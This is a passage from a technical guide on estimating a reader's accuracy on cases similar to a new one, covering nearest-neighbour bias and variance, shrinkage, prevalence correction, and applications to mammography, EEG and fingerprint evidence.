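With equal weights, the standard error is largest when the reader is right half the time, at √(0.25 / k). That is about 0.16 for 10 neighbours and 0.05 for 100. A larger k lowers this maximum but also brings in cases less like the new one.

The table shows how the two effects combine for the reader from the first section, who is right on 95% of 900 typical cases and 60% of 100 atypical ones. The new case is atypical, so the correct estimate is 60%. The table assumes a perfect similarity measure, which ranks all 100 atypical cases as closer to it than any typical one. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the bias and the standard error.

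| k | Average estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical size of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 60% | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 60% | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 77.5% | 17.5 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 91.5% | 31.5 | 0.8 | 31.5 |

With k at 1,000, the estimate is the overall accuracy. It has the smallest standard error in the table but is the farthest from the truth. A confidence interval calculated from that standard error would be narrow and would miss the true accuracy. In practice, accuracy usually changes more gradually, so the bias grows slowly as k rises, and no single value of k stands out as clearly.

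The bandwidth h has the same effect as k. In the five-case example, halving h to 0.5 leaves cases D and E with no weight. The estimate changes only from 0.53 to 0.56, but the effective sample size falls from 4.1 to 2.3.

Researchers who use local accuracy to choose among classifiers often work with very few neighbours. In *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection*, Souza, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018) tried 3 to 15 neighbours on 20 public data sets. The worst-case standard error of an accuracy estimate is 29 percentage points with 3 neighbours and 13 with 15. Such an estimate may still pick the better of two classifiers more often than not, but it is too rough to quote to a patient as the chance that a verdict is right. Souza and colleagues also note that these selection methods struggled to find a classifier that would get a case right, even when one was certain to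 be available. The methods made more mistakes on cases whose neighbours mostly had a different correct answer, as a benign mole would if most of its neighbours were melanomas.

### When there are many features

Adding features to the similarity measure makes it harder to find close neighbours. Suppose each feature is spread evenly over its range and unrelated to the others. A range that holds 1% of the cases spans 1% of a single feature. With two features, a square that holds 1% of the cases has to span 10% of each, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With d features, the side of the cube is 0.01^(1/d) of each feature's range:

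| Number of features | Share of each range needed to hold 1% of cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 79% |

If age is one of ten such features and the women in a record are between 50 and 70, the "nearest" 1% of cases to a 60-year-old could include women from about 54 to 66. These cases would span a similar share of the range on each of the other nine features.

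Cannings, Berrett and Samworth (2017), in *Local Nearest Neighbour Classification with Applications to Semi-Supervised Learning*, derived how much this costs for a closely related task, in which the k nearest cases vote on which of two labels to give a new case. They measured how many more mistakes this method makes than the best possible rule. With at least five features and few extreme values, the excess is approximately

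B₁/k + B₂ × (k/n)^(4/d)

where n is the number of labelled cases, d is the number of features, and B₁ and B₂ are constants that depend on the data. The B₁ term comes from chance and shrinks as k grows. The B₂ term comes from using unlike cases, and it grows with k. The squared error of a local accuracy estimate has the same form, with different constants, if accuracy varies smoothly.

The best k is proportional to n^(4/(d+4)), and the total excess is then inversely proportional to the same quantity. Halving the excess therefore takes about 5 times as many cases with 5 features, 11 times as many with 10, and 64 times as many with 20. These ratios hold only for large records, but they show why an analyst should prefer a short list of features known to affect the reader's errors. The number of cases needed often grows more slowly than the formula suggests because real features are correlated.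 Older women tend to have less dense breasts, for example, so close neighbours in age and density are easier to find than close neighbours in two unrelated features.

Cannings and colleagues also show that using fewer neighbours helps where cases are sparse. There, the 100th neighbour can be very far away, so a smaller k reduces bias by more than it increases noise. Their method uses unlabelled cases to measure how sparse an area is. A screening service could do the same, since it usually has far more mammograms than confirmed answers. It can't count correct verdicts on images without a reference standard, but it can use those images to estimate how common similar ones are.

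### Cross-validation

The formulas for the best k contain constants that nobody knows for a real record. Chen and Shah report this as a major criticism of the theory, because the error bounds depend on properties, such as smoothness, that are hard to estimate from data. Analysts therefore usually choose k by trying several values on the record itself.

For each candidate value of k, the analyst hides one past case, along with any others from the same patient, and estimates local accuracy from the k nearest remaining cases. The analyst then scores the estimate against the actual result by the squared difference (c_i − â_i)². If the estimate was 0.8, a correct verdict scores 0.04 and an incorrect one scores 0.64. After repeating this for every case, the analyst averages the scores and picks the k with the lowest average. The same procedure works for choosing the bandwidth.

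The scores for different values of k can be very close, because even a perfect estimate can't predict each individual verdict. In the record of 1,000 cases, someone who knew the true accuracy on both kinds of case would score about 0.067 on average, and someone who always used the overall accuracy would score about 0.078. The expected scores for k = 50 and k = 100 are 0.068 and 0.067. Chance could easily reverse such a small difference, so it makes sense to treat nearly equal scores as a tie and check whether the local estimate changes much between those values of k.

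Cross-validation also favours common cases, since it chooses the k that works best on average. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 cases were atypical, and that accuracy was still 95% on typical cases and 60% on atypical ones. Using 100 neighbours would give a better average score than using 10, because the estimates for the 990 typical cases would be less noisy. But an atypical case would then get 10 neighbours of its own kind and 90 typical ones, for an estimate of about 91.5%. A maximum distance prevents this if it excludes the 90 typical cases. The analyst then has only 10 neighbours and a wide interval that reflects the uncertainty. Another way to handle so few cases is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a prior value.

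When the estimates for some hidden cases are badly wrong, Chen and Shah recommend looking at those cases' neighbours, because the neighbours often suggest what is wrong with the features or the distance. If most of the badly estimated cases are women with surgical scars, for example, scarring should probably be a feature. The analyst then needs fresh cases to judge the final estimate, since the hidden cases have already influenced the choice of k and the features.

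### Before and after the verdict

The right measure depends on whether the reader has already given a verdict on the new case. A clinic deciding whether to send a mammogram to a particular radiologist needs her accuracy, sensitivity or specificity on similar cases. Once the radiologist has recalled the patient, the clinic needs the probability that this recall is right, so the analyst should use only the similar cases that she also recalled. The proportion of those recalls that were correct is a local positive predictive value.

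Every measure uses the same weighted formula on a different selection of neighbours. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 similar women and equal weights. Ten of the women had cancer, and the reader recalled six of those ten and 54 healthy women.

| Measure | Neighbours counted | Correct verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | All 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% |
| Local sensitivity | 10 with cancer | 6 | 60% |
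| Local specificity | 990 without cancer | 936 | 94.5% |
| Local positive predictive value | 60 recalled | 6 | 10% |
| Local negative predictive value | 940 cleared | 936 | 99.6% |

Before the verdict, there is a 94.2% chance that the reader will be right. That chance rises to 99.6% if the reader clears the woman and drops to 10% if the reader recalls her. Quoting the local accuracy of 94.2% to her after a recall would badly mislead her, even though the neighbours were well chosen and the arithmetic was correct.

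Selecting neighbours by verdict also makes the sample smaller. The 10% comes from 60 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 20%. The sensitivity comes from ten cases, and its interval runs from 31% to 83%. To base the predictive value on 100 recalled neighbours, the analyst would have to search about 1,700 similar women instead of 1,000, and the additional women would be less like the new case. The analyst should therefore keep the same maximum distance when selecting by verdict.

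The same selection changes the result for the five cases in the earlier example. If the new verdict is positive and the reader also gave positive verdicts on cases A, C and D, their weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The estimate is then 1.4 / 2.0, or 0.70, and the effective sample size drops from 4.1 to 2.6.

This distinction goes back at least to Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*. They wanted to combine several classifiers by using, for each new case, the one that had been most accurate on similar cases, or neighbours. They compared two measures of this accuracy. Overall local accuracy is the share of all the neighbours that a classifier labelled correctly. Local class accuracy is the share it labelled correctly among only the neighbours to which it gave the same label as it gave the new case. They preferred the second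 measure, which in medical terms is the local predictive value. Tests on five real data sets favoured their approach over some other ways of combining classifiers. An earlier conference paper of the same name by Woods, Bowyer and Kegelmeyer (1996) reports that the method outperformed other recent ones on a problem in mammogram analysis.

Later authors don't always mean the same thing by local class accuracy. In DESlib's *Local Classifier Accuracy (LCA)*, as in Woods and colleagues, it is the share of neighbours assigned to a class that truly belong to it. But DESlib's *Local Class Accuracy (LCA)* and *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (2022) define it as accuracy on only the neighbours that truly belong to the predicted class, which is the local sensitivity. For a recall in the example above, the first definition gives 10% and the second gives 60%. Anyone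 who uses published code or figures should check which neighbours are in the denominator.

Some methods replace the right-or-wrong score c_i with the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. *Cost-sensitive Hierarchical Clustering for Dynamic Classifier Selection* (2020) describes two of these, called "a priori" and "a posteriori". These methods can distinguish between classifiers that got the same number of neighbours right, but the result no longer measures how often the reader is correct. With two possible answers, a classifier that gave the correct one a 55% probability on every neighbour would score 0.55, even though it was right every time.

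### Test sets with too many positive cases

Predictive values from a test set are usually too high for ordinary practice, because researchers add positive cases. In AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago explains that cancer is so uncommon in screening that researchers have to screen a large number of women to get good statistics. Researchers avoid this by using test sets with a much higher proportion of cancers. The set in AuntMinnie's *Classification offers help for dismissed true-positive CAD marks* contained 136 mammograms with lesions and 136 normal ones, and the three radiologists who read them knew that the mix was artificial.

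If prevalence is π, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × π / ( sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) )

*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* reports that seven breast radiologists who read 70 mammograms without computer help had an average sensitivity of 74%, specificity of 79% and positive predictive value of 52%. These rates imply that about 15 of the 70 cases, or 21%, had a mass. With that prevalence, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 49%, close to the published 52%, which is the average of the seven radiologists' separate values. With a prevalence of 1%, it gives 3.5%, so only about one in 29 positive verdicts would be right, compared with about half on the test set.

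For a local estimate, the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence should all be for women like the new one. Alternatively, the analyst can correct the weights and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. If π_t is the prevalence in the test set and π is the prevalence in the whole population that the new case comes from, the corrected weights are

- w_i × π / π_t for a past case with the disease
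- w_i × (1 − π) / (1 − π_t) for a past case without it

For the 70 mammograms, weighting each case with a mass by 0.047 and each normal case by 1.26 again gives a predictive value of 3.5%. This method needs no separate figure for prevalence among similar women, because the neighbours' corrected weights already reflect it.

Both corrections are valid only if readers have the same sensitivity and specificity in ordinary practice as on the test set. The PERFORMS results make that doubtful, and the predictive value depends especially heavily on specificity. If the radiologists' specificity were 95% in routine screening, close to the figure for first readers in the British data of Kelly and colleagues, the predictive value at a prevalence of 1% would be 13% instead of 3.5%. A small sample of routine cases with known answers is therefore worth adding to a large test set.

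### Early studies of mammography software

Habas, Tourassi and colleagues (2005), in *A novel technique for assessing the case-specific reliability of decisions made*, applied this method to software that looks for masses in mammograms. They used 1,337 regions cut from mammograms, 681 containing masses and 656 showing normal tissue, and trained two types of neural network to tell these apart using eight features of each region's shape and structure. For each new region, they found similar regions with known answers, measured how well the network had done on them, and rejected its decision if the error was above a limit.

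As they made the limit stricter, they rejected more decisions, and the AUC on the rest rose from 0.88 to 0.98 for one network and from 0.86 to 0.97 for the other. The higher figures apply only to the decisions kept under the strictest limit. A hospital would also have to handle the rejected decisions, so the benefit depends on how many there are.

*Probabilistic framework for reliability analysis of information-theoretic CAD systems in mammography* (Habas, Zurada and colleagues, 2006), a follow-up, avoided this problem by sorting the cases into groups instead of rejecting some of them. It adapted the method to a different kind of system, which compares images without a list of features. The AUC was 0.92 for cases with high estimated reliability, 0.84 for medium and 0.78 for low.

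*Reliability analysis framework for computer-assisted medical decision systems*, published in *Medical Physics* in 2007, describes the group's method more fully. The study used the same number of regions and features as before and added a third type of classifier, a support vector machine. For all three classifiers, the AUC was significantly higher where estimated local accuracy was high than where it was low. The method required no additional training and did not depend on how the classifier worked.

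These studies are good evidence that accuracy on similar cases can separate more reliable decisions from less reliable ones. They are weaker evidence that the estimates of local accuracy were correct, because the AUC depends only on how the system ranks cases. The three groups in the 2006 study could have had the same AUCs even if every estimate had been 20 points too high. About half of the 1,337 regions contained masses, so the local accuracies in that data set wouldn't apply directly to screening.

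The same group later tried a measure of reliability that doesn't use past verdicts. In *Reliability assessment of ensemble classifiers*, Mazurowski, Zurada and Tourassi (2008) combined several classifiers and treated disagreement among them as a sign that the joint decision was unreliable. In a test on 1,820 regions, this measure identified decisions that could not be trusted. It correlated only weakly with the system's output, so it contained information that the output did not. Disagreement is easy to measure for a new case, even one with no close neighbours in the record. However, classifiers trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, and finding out how often that happens requires a record of past verdicts.

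Wang, Park and Zheng (2011), in *Assessment of Performance and Reliability of Computer-Aided Detection Scheme*, examined how similar the neighbours need to be. Their system judged a suspicious region by retrieving similar ones from a database of 1,500 masses and 1,500 normal regions. When they raised the minimum similarity for neighbours step by step, the AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.932. But at the stricter levels, fewer masses than normal regions had usable matches in the database. Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting subtle masses more accurately requires a large and diverse database. An analyst who shortens the maximum distance should therefore count how many of the remaining neighbours have the disease, because the estimate of local sensitivity comes entirely from them.

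## What to do when few similar decisions are on record

A large record can still contain very few cases like the new one, especially if the condition is rare. An analyst with only five or ten similar cases can reduce the effect of chance on the estimate by adding information from the reader's other cases, from other readers, or from a model of how the reader decides. But each of these adds an assumption that the analyst can't confirm with so few similar cases.

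### Eight positive recordings

Status epilepticus is a prolonged seizure or run of seizures that can injure the brain if doctors don't treat it quickly. They can look for it on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) asked seven experts to read EEGs from three American hospital systems. Five read all 604 recordings, and the other two read 382. An AI system from Ceribell, which employs several of the co-authors, also read all 604.

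The reference standard was the experts' majority verdict, which was status epilepticus in only eight recordings. The table covers the five experts who read every recording. The counts and 95% intervals (Wilson's, as in the previous section) are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reader | Caught, out of 8 | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 2% to 47% | 100% |
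| Reviewer 1 | 6 | 75% | 41% to 93% | 99.0% |
| Reviewer 5 | 6 | 75% | 41% to 93% | 99.3% |
| Reviewer 6 | 7 | 87.5% | 53% to 98% | 98.3% |
| Reviewer 4 | 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% | 86.1% |
| AI system | 7 | 87.5% | 53% to 98% | 93.9% |

One more or one fewer correct verdict changes a reader's sensitivity by 12.5 points, so the data can't show whether Reviewer 6 is better than Reviewer 1, or whether the AI system is better than either. Specificity is much more certain, to within about three points, because it comes from 596 recordings. These figures are for all patients. For one kind of patient, an analyst might have only two or three positive recordings from which to estimate sensitivity.

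Reviewer 2 diagnosed status epilepticus once in 604 recordings, and Reviewer 4 did so about 91 times. This gap is too large to be chance, but it may be a poor measure of skill. According to Alsherbini and colleagues, some experts label only unequivocal cases, while others label more liberally and raise more false alarms.

The reference standard is also unreliable. Each expert's own vote counted towards the majority, which made the expert more likely to agree with it. When the researchers left out Reviewer 1's vote, the number of positive recordings fell from 8 to 5, and Reviewer 1 had caught 3 of those 5. With panels of three experts, the number ranged from 4 to 18, depending on who was on the panel. The methods below can reduce the effect of chance on an estimate, but they can't correct a wrong reference standard.

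### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls an estimate from a few cases towards a value chosen beforehand, called the prior value. If â is the estimate from the neighbours, n is their effective sample size, p is the prior value, and m is the number of cases the prior counts for, then

shrunk estimate = (n × â + m × p) / (n + m)

The prior has the same effect as adding m imaginary cases to the record, with the reader right on a fraction p of them. Suppose a reader was right on 12 of 20 neighbours, and m is 10. If p is the reader's overall accuracy of 0.915, the estimate is (12 + 9.15) / 30, or about 0.71. If p is chance, or 0.5, the estimate is (12 + 5) / 30, or about 0.57. The table shows that the choice of p matters less as the number of neighbours grows.

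| Neighbours | Correct | Without shrinkage | Prior of 0.915 | Prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no estimate | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

With n neighbours, the gap between the two columns on the right is 4.15 / (n + 10), so the analyst needs 73 neighbours to reduce it to five percentage points.

Shrinkage also makes the uncertainty look smaller. Without it, the 95% interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 39% to 78%. With the prior of 0.915, a standard Bayesian calculation gives about 53% to 85%. That interval is narrower because the calculation counts the ten imaginary cases as real ones.

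### Shrinking towards the overall average

Overall accuracy is the most convenient prior value because it can be calculated from any record, but local accuracy was meant to replace it. With no neighbours, the formula returns the overall accuracy, 0.915, so a program that applies the formula automatically would report high accuracy even for a case unlike any in the record.

The table shows the damage for the reader from the first section, who is right on 95% of typical cases and 60% of atypical ones. It assumes 20 neighbours, all of the same kind as the new case, and a prior with the same weight as 10 cases. As before, the typical size of the error combines bias and chance.

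| New case | True accuracy | Average shrunk estimate | Typical error without shrinkage | Typical error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 95% | 93.8% | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Atypical | 60% | 70.5% | 11.0 points | 12.8 points |

Shrinkage improves estimates for typical cases but worsens them for atypical ones, where it overstates the reader's accuracy by 10.5 points on average. Since nine in ten of this reader's cases are typical, shrinkage reduces the average squared error over the whole record by about a fifth. Someone choosing a method by cross-validation would therefore use shrinkage, even though the atypical cases are the reason for making a local estimate.

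The formula assumes that the new kind of case is like a random draw from all the kinds in the record. This is reasonable for an ordinary case with few similar cases in a small record. It is a poor assumption for a case an analyst picked out because it looks unusual, or one with a feature known to cause errors.

A better prior value comes from a broader group that still shares the important feature. Suppose a radiologist has read mammograms from six women with extremely dense breasts and cancer, and caught three of the cancers. In Payne and colleagues' British data, sensitivity was 66.6% for all women and 51.3% for those with extremely dense breasts. With a prior worth 10 cases, shrinking the radiologist's estimated sensitivity towards the first figure gives 60%, and shrinking it towards the second gives 51%. The second is the better choice, but two people read each mammogram in that study,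 so even 51.3% may be too high for one person working alone.

The accuracy expected from guessing can serve as a cautious prior, but only for some questions. A reader who guesses will be right half the time on a test with equal numbers of two possible answers, but only a tenth of the time if there are ten equally common diagnoses. For sensitivity, 50% has no special meaning, because a reader can reach any sensitivity by guessing "cancer" more or less often.

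### How much weight to give the prior

The right weight depends on how much the reader's accuracy differs between kinds of case. If accuracy hardly differs, the other cases are very informative about this one, and m should be large. Let p be the average accuracy across kinds and s the standard deviation. The usual statistical model for proportions, the beta distribution, then gives

m = p(1 − p) / s² − 1

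If a reader's accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 12 points, then m, the number of cases the prior is worth, is about 10. With a standard deviation of 4 points m is 99, and with 20 points it is 3. An analyst who sets m to 10 is therefore making a claim about how much the reader's accuracy varies, and should be ready to defend it.

The measured spread in accuracy between kinds of case is larger than the real spread, because chance adds to the differences. Suppose an analyst sorts a record into kinds with 20 cases each, and the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points around 80%. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points. Subtracting the squares (225 − 80) and taking the square root gives about 12 points for the real differences. With only three or four kinds, the estimate of s is very rough, so it makes sense to try several values of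 m.

### Neighbours with the same confidence score

Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, applies shrinkage to neighbours, here past cases with a similar AI confidence score. The Local Predictive Value is the share of correct predictions among these past cases. The Credible Predictive Value combines that share with a prior based on the system's overall predictive values, and gives a distribution of plausible values for the chance that the prediction is right.

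Suppose a system calls a scan positive with a confidence of 0.82. It called eight past scans positive with confidence between 0.80 and 0.84, and six of those patients had the disease, so the Local Predictive Value is 75%. If the system's overall positive predictive value is 90% and the prior counts for 10 cases (a weight chosen only for illustration), the average Credible Predictive Value is (6 + 9) / (8 + 10), or 83%.

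Cabitza tested both measures on benchmark sets of medical images, and treats a divergence between them as a sign that the local evidence is insufficient or misleading. With the shrinkage formula above, the size of the divergence is

m / (n + m) × (difference between the overall and local values)

In the example, the two measures diverge by 8 points. If 100 past scans had similar scores and the predictions were right for only 50 of them, the measures would be 50% and 54%, only 4 points apart. A large divergence therefore points to thin evidence, but a small one doesn't mean the prediction is reliable.

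Both measures compare cases by confidence alone, so they leave out other differences between cases. The reader who claims 91.5% confidence on every case would get the same Local Predictive Value for typical and atypical cases, and shrinking towards an overall predictive value wouldn't separate them either. The measures are most useful when the record has scores but no description of the cases. If the record also describes the cases, the analyst can restrict the neighbours to cases of the same kind with similar scores, but this leaves even fewer neighbours.

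### Borrowing from other readers

When a reader has few similar decisions on record, other readers may have many. Morrison (2022), in *A method to convert traditional fingerprint ACE / ACE-V outputs*, uses other examiners' decisions to work out how much weight a fingerprint examiner's conclusion deserves. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 24 practising examiners each judged the same 12 pairs of prints, which the organizers had chosen to be difficult. Seven pairs came from the same finger and five from different fingers.

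The method calculates a likelihood ratio for each conclusion an examiner can reach. For a declared match, this is

P(examiner declares a match | same source) / P(examiner declares a match | different sources)

A ratio of 12 means that the examiner is 12 times as likely to declare a match when the prints come from the same finger as when they don't. Multiplying the odds of a common source before the fingerprint evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the odds were even, the probability of a common source rises to 92%. If they were 1 to 100, it rises only to 11%, because a common source was so unlikely to begin with. Most positive mammograms are false alarms for the same reason, since few of the women screened have cancer.

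One examiner declared a match on five of the seven same-source pairs and on none of the five different-source pairs. The simple likelihood ratio is 5/7 divided by zero, which is infinite. Five different-source pairs are too few to show that this examiner never makes a false match, so Morrison adds a prior to both the numerator and the denominator, and the result is called a Bayes factor.

Morrison first uses a weak prior that favours neither result. It adds 7/12 of a match and 7/12 of a non-match to the same-source pairs, and 5/12 of each to the different-source pairs:

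- same source: (5 + 0.583) / (7 + 1.167) = 0.684
- different sources: (0 + 0.417) / (5 + 0.833) = 0.0714

The Bayes factor is 0.684 / 0.0714, or 9.57. Morrison then does the same calculation for each of the other 23 examiners, averages their results, and uses the averages as a new prior for this examiner. They amount to 4.93 matches and 3.24 non-matches for same-source pairs, and 0.591 matches and 5.24 non-matches for different-source pairs:

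- same source: (5 + 4.93) / (7 + 8.17) = 0.655
- different sources: (0 + 0.591) / (5 + 5.83) = 0.0545

The Bayes factor rises to 12.0. Morrison warns that with so few pairs, probably only the first digit of these figures is meaningful, so both are "about 10".

An inconclusive verdict also has a Bayes factor. For this examiner, it was 1/1.25 with the weak prior and 1.22 with the prior from colleagues, so using the colleagues' prior changed which side the verdict supported. For many of the 24 examiners, an inconclusive verdict was slight evidence that the prints came from the same finger.

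The number of test pairs limits how strong the evidence can get. With the weak prior, the highest possible Bayes factor for a match is 13, which an examiner reaches by getting all 12 pairs right. Borrowing can raise the limit to 25, but only if everyone has a perfect score. Morrison considers this limit desirable because a stronger claim should require more correct answers.

The prior's weight is less well justified. Morrison averages the other examiners' results instead of adding them up, so all 23 together count for about eight same-source pairs and six different-source pairs, no matter how much the examiners differ in performance. If they had all performed identically, their results would deserve far more weight, and the formula for m above would provide it.

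### When the reader is unlike the others

Borrowing assumes that the reader resembles the people who supplied the prior, and the estimate can be misleading if they differ. For example, four EEG experts besides Reviewer 2 read all 604 recordings, and together they caught 27 of a possible 32 cases of status epilepticus, or 84%. If we give that rate the weight of eight cases and combine it with Reviewer 2's one out of eight, we estimate Reviewer 2's sensitivity at (1 + 6.75) / 16, or 48%, well above the 12.5% observed.

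That is almost four times the measured rate, and Reviewer 2 diagnosed the condition only once in 604 recordings. With so few positive cases, the measured 12.5% could be too low, but the other 596 recordings are a reason to think Reviewer 2 really is much stricter than the other reviewers. A prior based on readers who give positive verdicts about as often as Reviewer 2 does would be more suitable.

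In their reanalysis of the FBI's fingerprint study, Hendricks and Neumann simulate examiners whose error rates can differ from the group's, then select the rates that best fit each examiner's own counts. They describe individual differences as one of the main points of dispute over how to interpret the study's published error rates.

### The dispute over pooled responses

Some researchers go further than Morrison and use other readers' results without adjusting them for the individual. Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, calculates likelihood ratios directly from large performance studies of fingerprints, bloodstain patterns, handwriting, footwear and firearms. The calculation is simple but ignores many differences between the studies and real casework, so Ypma advises treating the results as rough estimates.

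In *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024) use a more elaborate method to pool responses, and Warren and colleagues published another method the same year. In *Commentary on*, a letter about both papers, Morrison (2025) objects that neither method can give a likelihood ratio that is meaningful in a particular case. A court hears from one examiner, who may be substantially better or worse than average. The court needs the chance that this examiner would declare a match, and a model trained on everyone's responses doesn't supply it. The journal published the letter with responses from both groups.

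The argument for pooling starts from a different question, how to measure the strength of the evidence in a pair of prints. *Not all identification conclusions are equal* (Busey and Coon, 2023) uses the spread of experts' verdicts as a proxy for that strength. For one same-source pair, 28 examiners declared a match, 15 called it inconclusive, and three wrongly excluded a match. For another same-source pair, every examiner declared a match. If a laboratory had two examiners check the first pair, there is about a 37% chance that both would declare a match, and its report would then read the same as one on the second pair.

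To quantify the difference, Busey and Coon imagine a hidden scale running from strong support for different sources to strong support for the same source. They assume that examiners' impressions of a pair form a bell curve on this scale, and that each examiner's verdict depends on where the impression falls relative to fixed cut-offs. They use a model called an ordered probit to find the centre and width of the curve that best fit the verdicts. Comparing the curves for same-source and different-source pairs gives a likelihood ratio for each pair. The ratio was about 8 for the pair that divided the examiners and about 118,000 for the pair they agreed on.

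A ratio based on one examiner's average performance would treat those two matches as equally strong, which is a serious weakness. In Luby and colleagues' analysis of the FBI data, pairs differed more than examiners did, which suggests that ignoring differences between pairs can matter more than ignoring who the examiner was. But differences between examiners also matter in some fields. In the bullet study that Khan and Carriquiry examined, a small number of the 173 examiners made most of the errors, so the pooled rate was too high for most of the others and too low for those few.

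Pooling also has a practical problem, because dozens of experts won't have judged the new pair. As Morrison's letter describes it, Aggadi and colleagues propose showing the examiner six benchmark sets with known positions on the hidden scale and asking where the new items belong among them. They did not demonstrate this step. Placing the items would again depend on one person's judgement, and someone would have to measure its accuracy.

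An estimate of local accuracy should take into account both the individual's own results, as Morrison argues, and the kind of case, as Busey and Coon argue. It can do both if there is enough data. An analyst can use other readers' results on similar cases as the prior and update it with this reader's results on similar cases. If there are no results from this reader, the estimate is pooled from other readers, and the analyst should report it as the accuracy of readers in general.

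### Matching the conditions of the case

Morrison objects to pooling examiners, and in both the 2022 paper and the 2025 letter he also requires test items that reflect the conditions of the case. For fingerprints, he mentions in the letter how many ridge details are visible in the mark and whether the surface interferes with them. For cartridge cases, relevant conditions might include the calibre, the shape of the firing pin, and the number of cartridges fired from the gun. Harder conditions should lead to more inconclusive verdicts and to likelihood ratios closer to 1.

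He says that deciding whether two sets of conditions match takes subjective judgement and knowledge of the field, and he offers no formula for it. In the 2022 paper, he suggests that examiners and researchers should agree on a limited number of common sets of conditions, test each examiner on all of them, and print a table of Bayes factors for each. An examiner would then pick the set closest to the case and look up the figure.

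In his own example, he assumes that all 12 pairs represent a single set of conditions, although the organizers selected them only for being challenging. The Bayes factor of 12 is therefore an average over any differences among those pairs. Dividing them into two sets of conditions would leave about three same-source pairs in each. Matching conditions more closely leaves less data, the same trade-off an analyst faces when choosing the number of neighbours.

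Test conditions include whether the examiner knows it is a test. The letter cites a study by Scurich and colleagues in which firearms examiners gave substantially more inconclusive verdicts when they realized an item in their workload was a test. Morrison concludes that laboratories should hide test items among real cases and discard the responses of anyone who notices.

### Predicting the reader's verdicts

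Sometimes many similar cases have known answers, but the reader hasn't judged them. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) handle this by predicting what the reader would have said. Their participants used five facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, to decide whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Each participant first judged 20 people. A program fitted a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer) to those verdicts and turned the tree into if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For each new person, the program found the 10 most similar people in a large data set with known incomes, applied the participant's rules to them, and checked whether the resulting verdicts were right.

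The estimate is the average contribution of those 10 neighbours, where each contributes

w × correct + (1 − w) × 0.5, with w = 2 / (2 + distance)

"Correct" is 1 if the predicted verdict is right and 0 if wrong. A neighbour identical to the new case contributes 1 or 0. At a distance of 2, w is 0.5, so a right verdict contributes 0.75 and a wrong one 0.25. Very distant neighbours contribute about 0.5 either way. The researchers chose the 2 in the formula to match the median distance between people in the data.

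This shrinks the estimate towards chance by an amount that depends on how distant the neighbours are, not on how many there are. If all the neighbours are at a distance of 2 and the participant's rules are correct for all of them, the estimate is 0.75, whether there are 10 neighbours or 1,000. If the neighbours are all identical to the new case, the estimate is 1, which is too high to justify from only 10 cases. An analyst could correct this by adding a prior worth a few cases.

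Ma and colleagues tested the method on 30 people, who each judged 20 more cases without help. Each person's average estimated accuracy had a correlation of 0.48 with their actual accuracy. With 30 people, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.15 to 0.72. The calculation used one average per person, so it shows that the method can distinguish better participants from worse ones to some extent, but not that it can identify which cases a given participant will get wrong, which is what local accuracy requires.

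Another result comes closer to testing individual cases. The researchers looked at cases that either the participant or an AI system got right, but not both, and compared the participant's estimated accuracy with the AI system's confidence. Trusting whichever had the higher figure was right in 76.4% of these cases on average. A simpler rule, which trusted the AI system whenever its confidence was above 0.7, was right in 66.7%. The difference was statistically significant, though the researchers call it not very large. They later used the estimates in a larger experiment on how people take AI advice.

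The weak point is that the verdicts on the neighbours are predictions. The rules correctly predicted 80.7% of the participants' later verdicts, or 77.5% before the participants corrected them, so about one in five was wrong. If these mistakes are random, they pull every estimate towards 50%. When there are two possible answers, a person who is right on 90% of a group of cases would appear to be right on

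0.9 × 0.807 + 0.1 × 0.193 = 0.75

of them, and a person who is right on 60% would appear to be right on 56%. A real difference of 30 points shrinks to less than 20.

The mistakes may not be random, in which case the estimate can be too high or too low. A set of rules can make experts look worse on unusual cases because it leaves out exceptions they know about. It can also make people look better than they are, because it applies the same rule every time, while people get tired and overlook things. Ma and colleagues caution that some participants decided by intuition, which rules can't capture, and that rules may not suit images or text. For a radiologist, the method would require a model that predicts her verdict on any mammogram, and fitting one would probably take more of her past decisions than directly estimating her accuracy on similar mammograms.

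Hospitals rarely need this step for AI readers, because they can run the system on any similar scans that have known answers and weren't in its training data.

### Models that learn from every case

Instead of looking up neighbours, an analyst can fit one model to the whole record, with all its readers and kinds of case. Morrison's letter suggests logistic regression with one set of terms for the examiner, one for the conditions, and one for combinations of the two. A simplified version for right and wrong verdicts is

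log( P / (1 − P) ) = average + reader term + condition term + combination term

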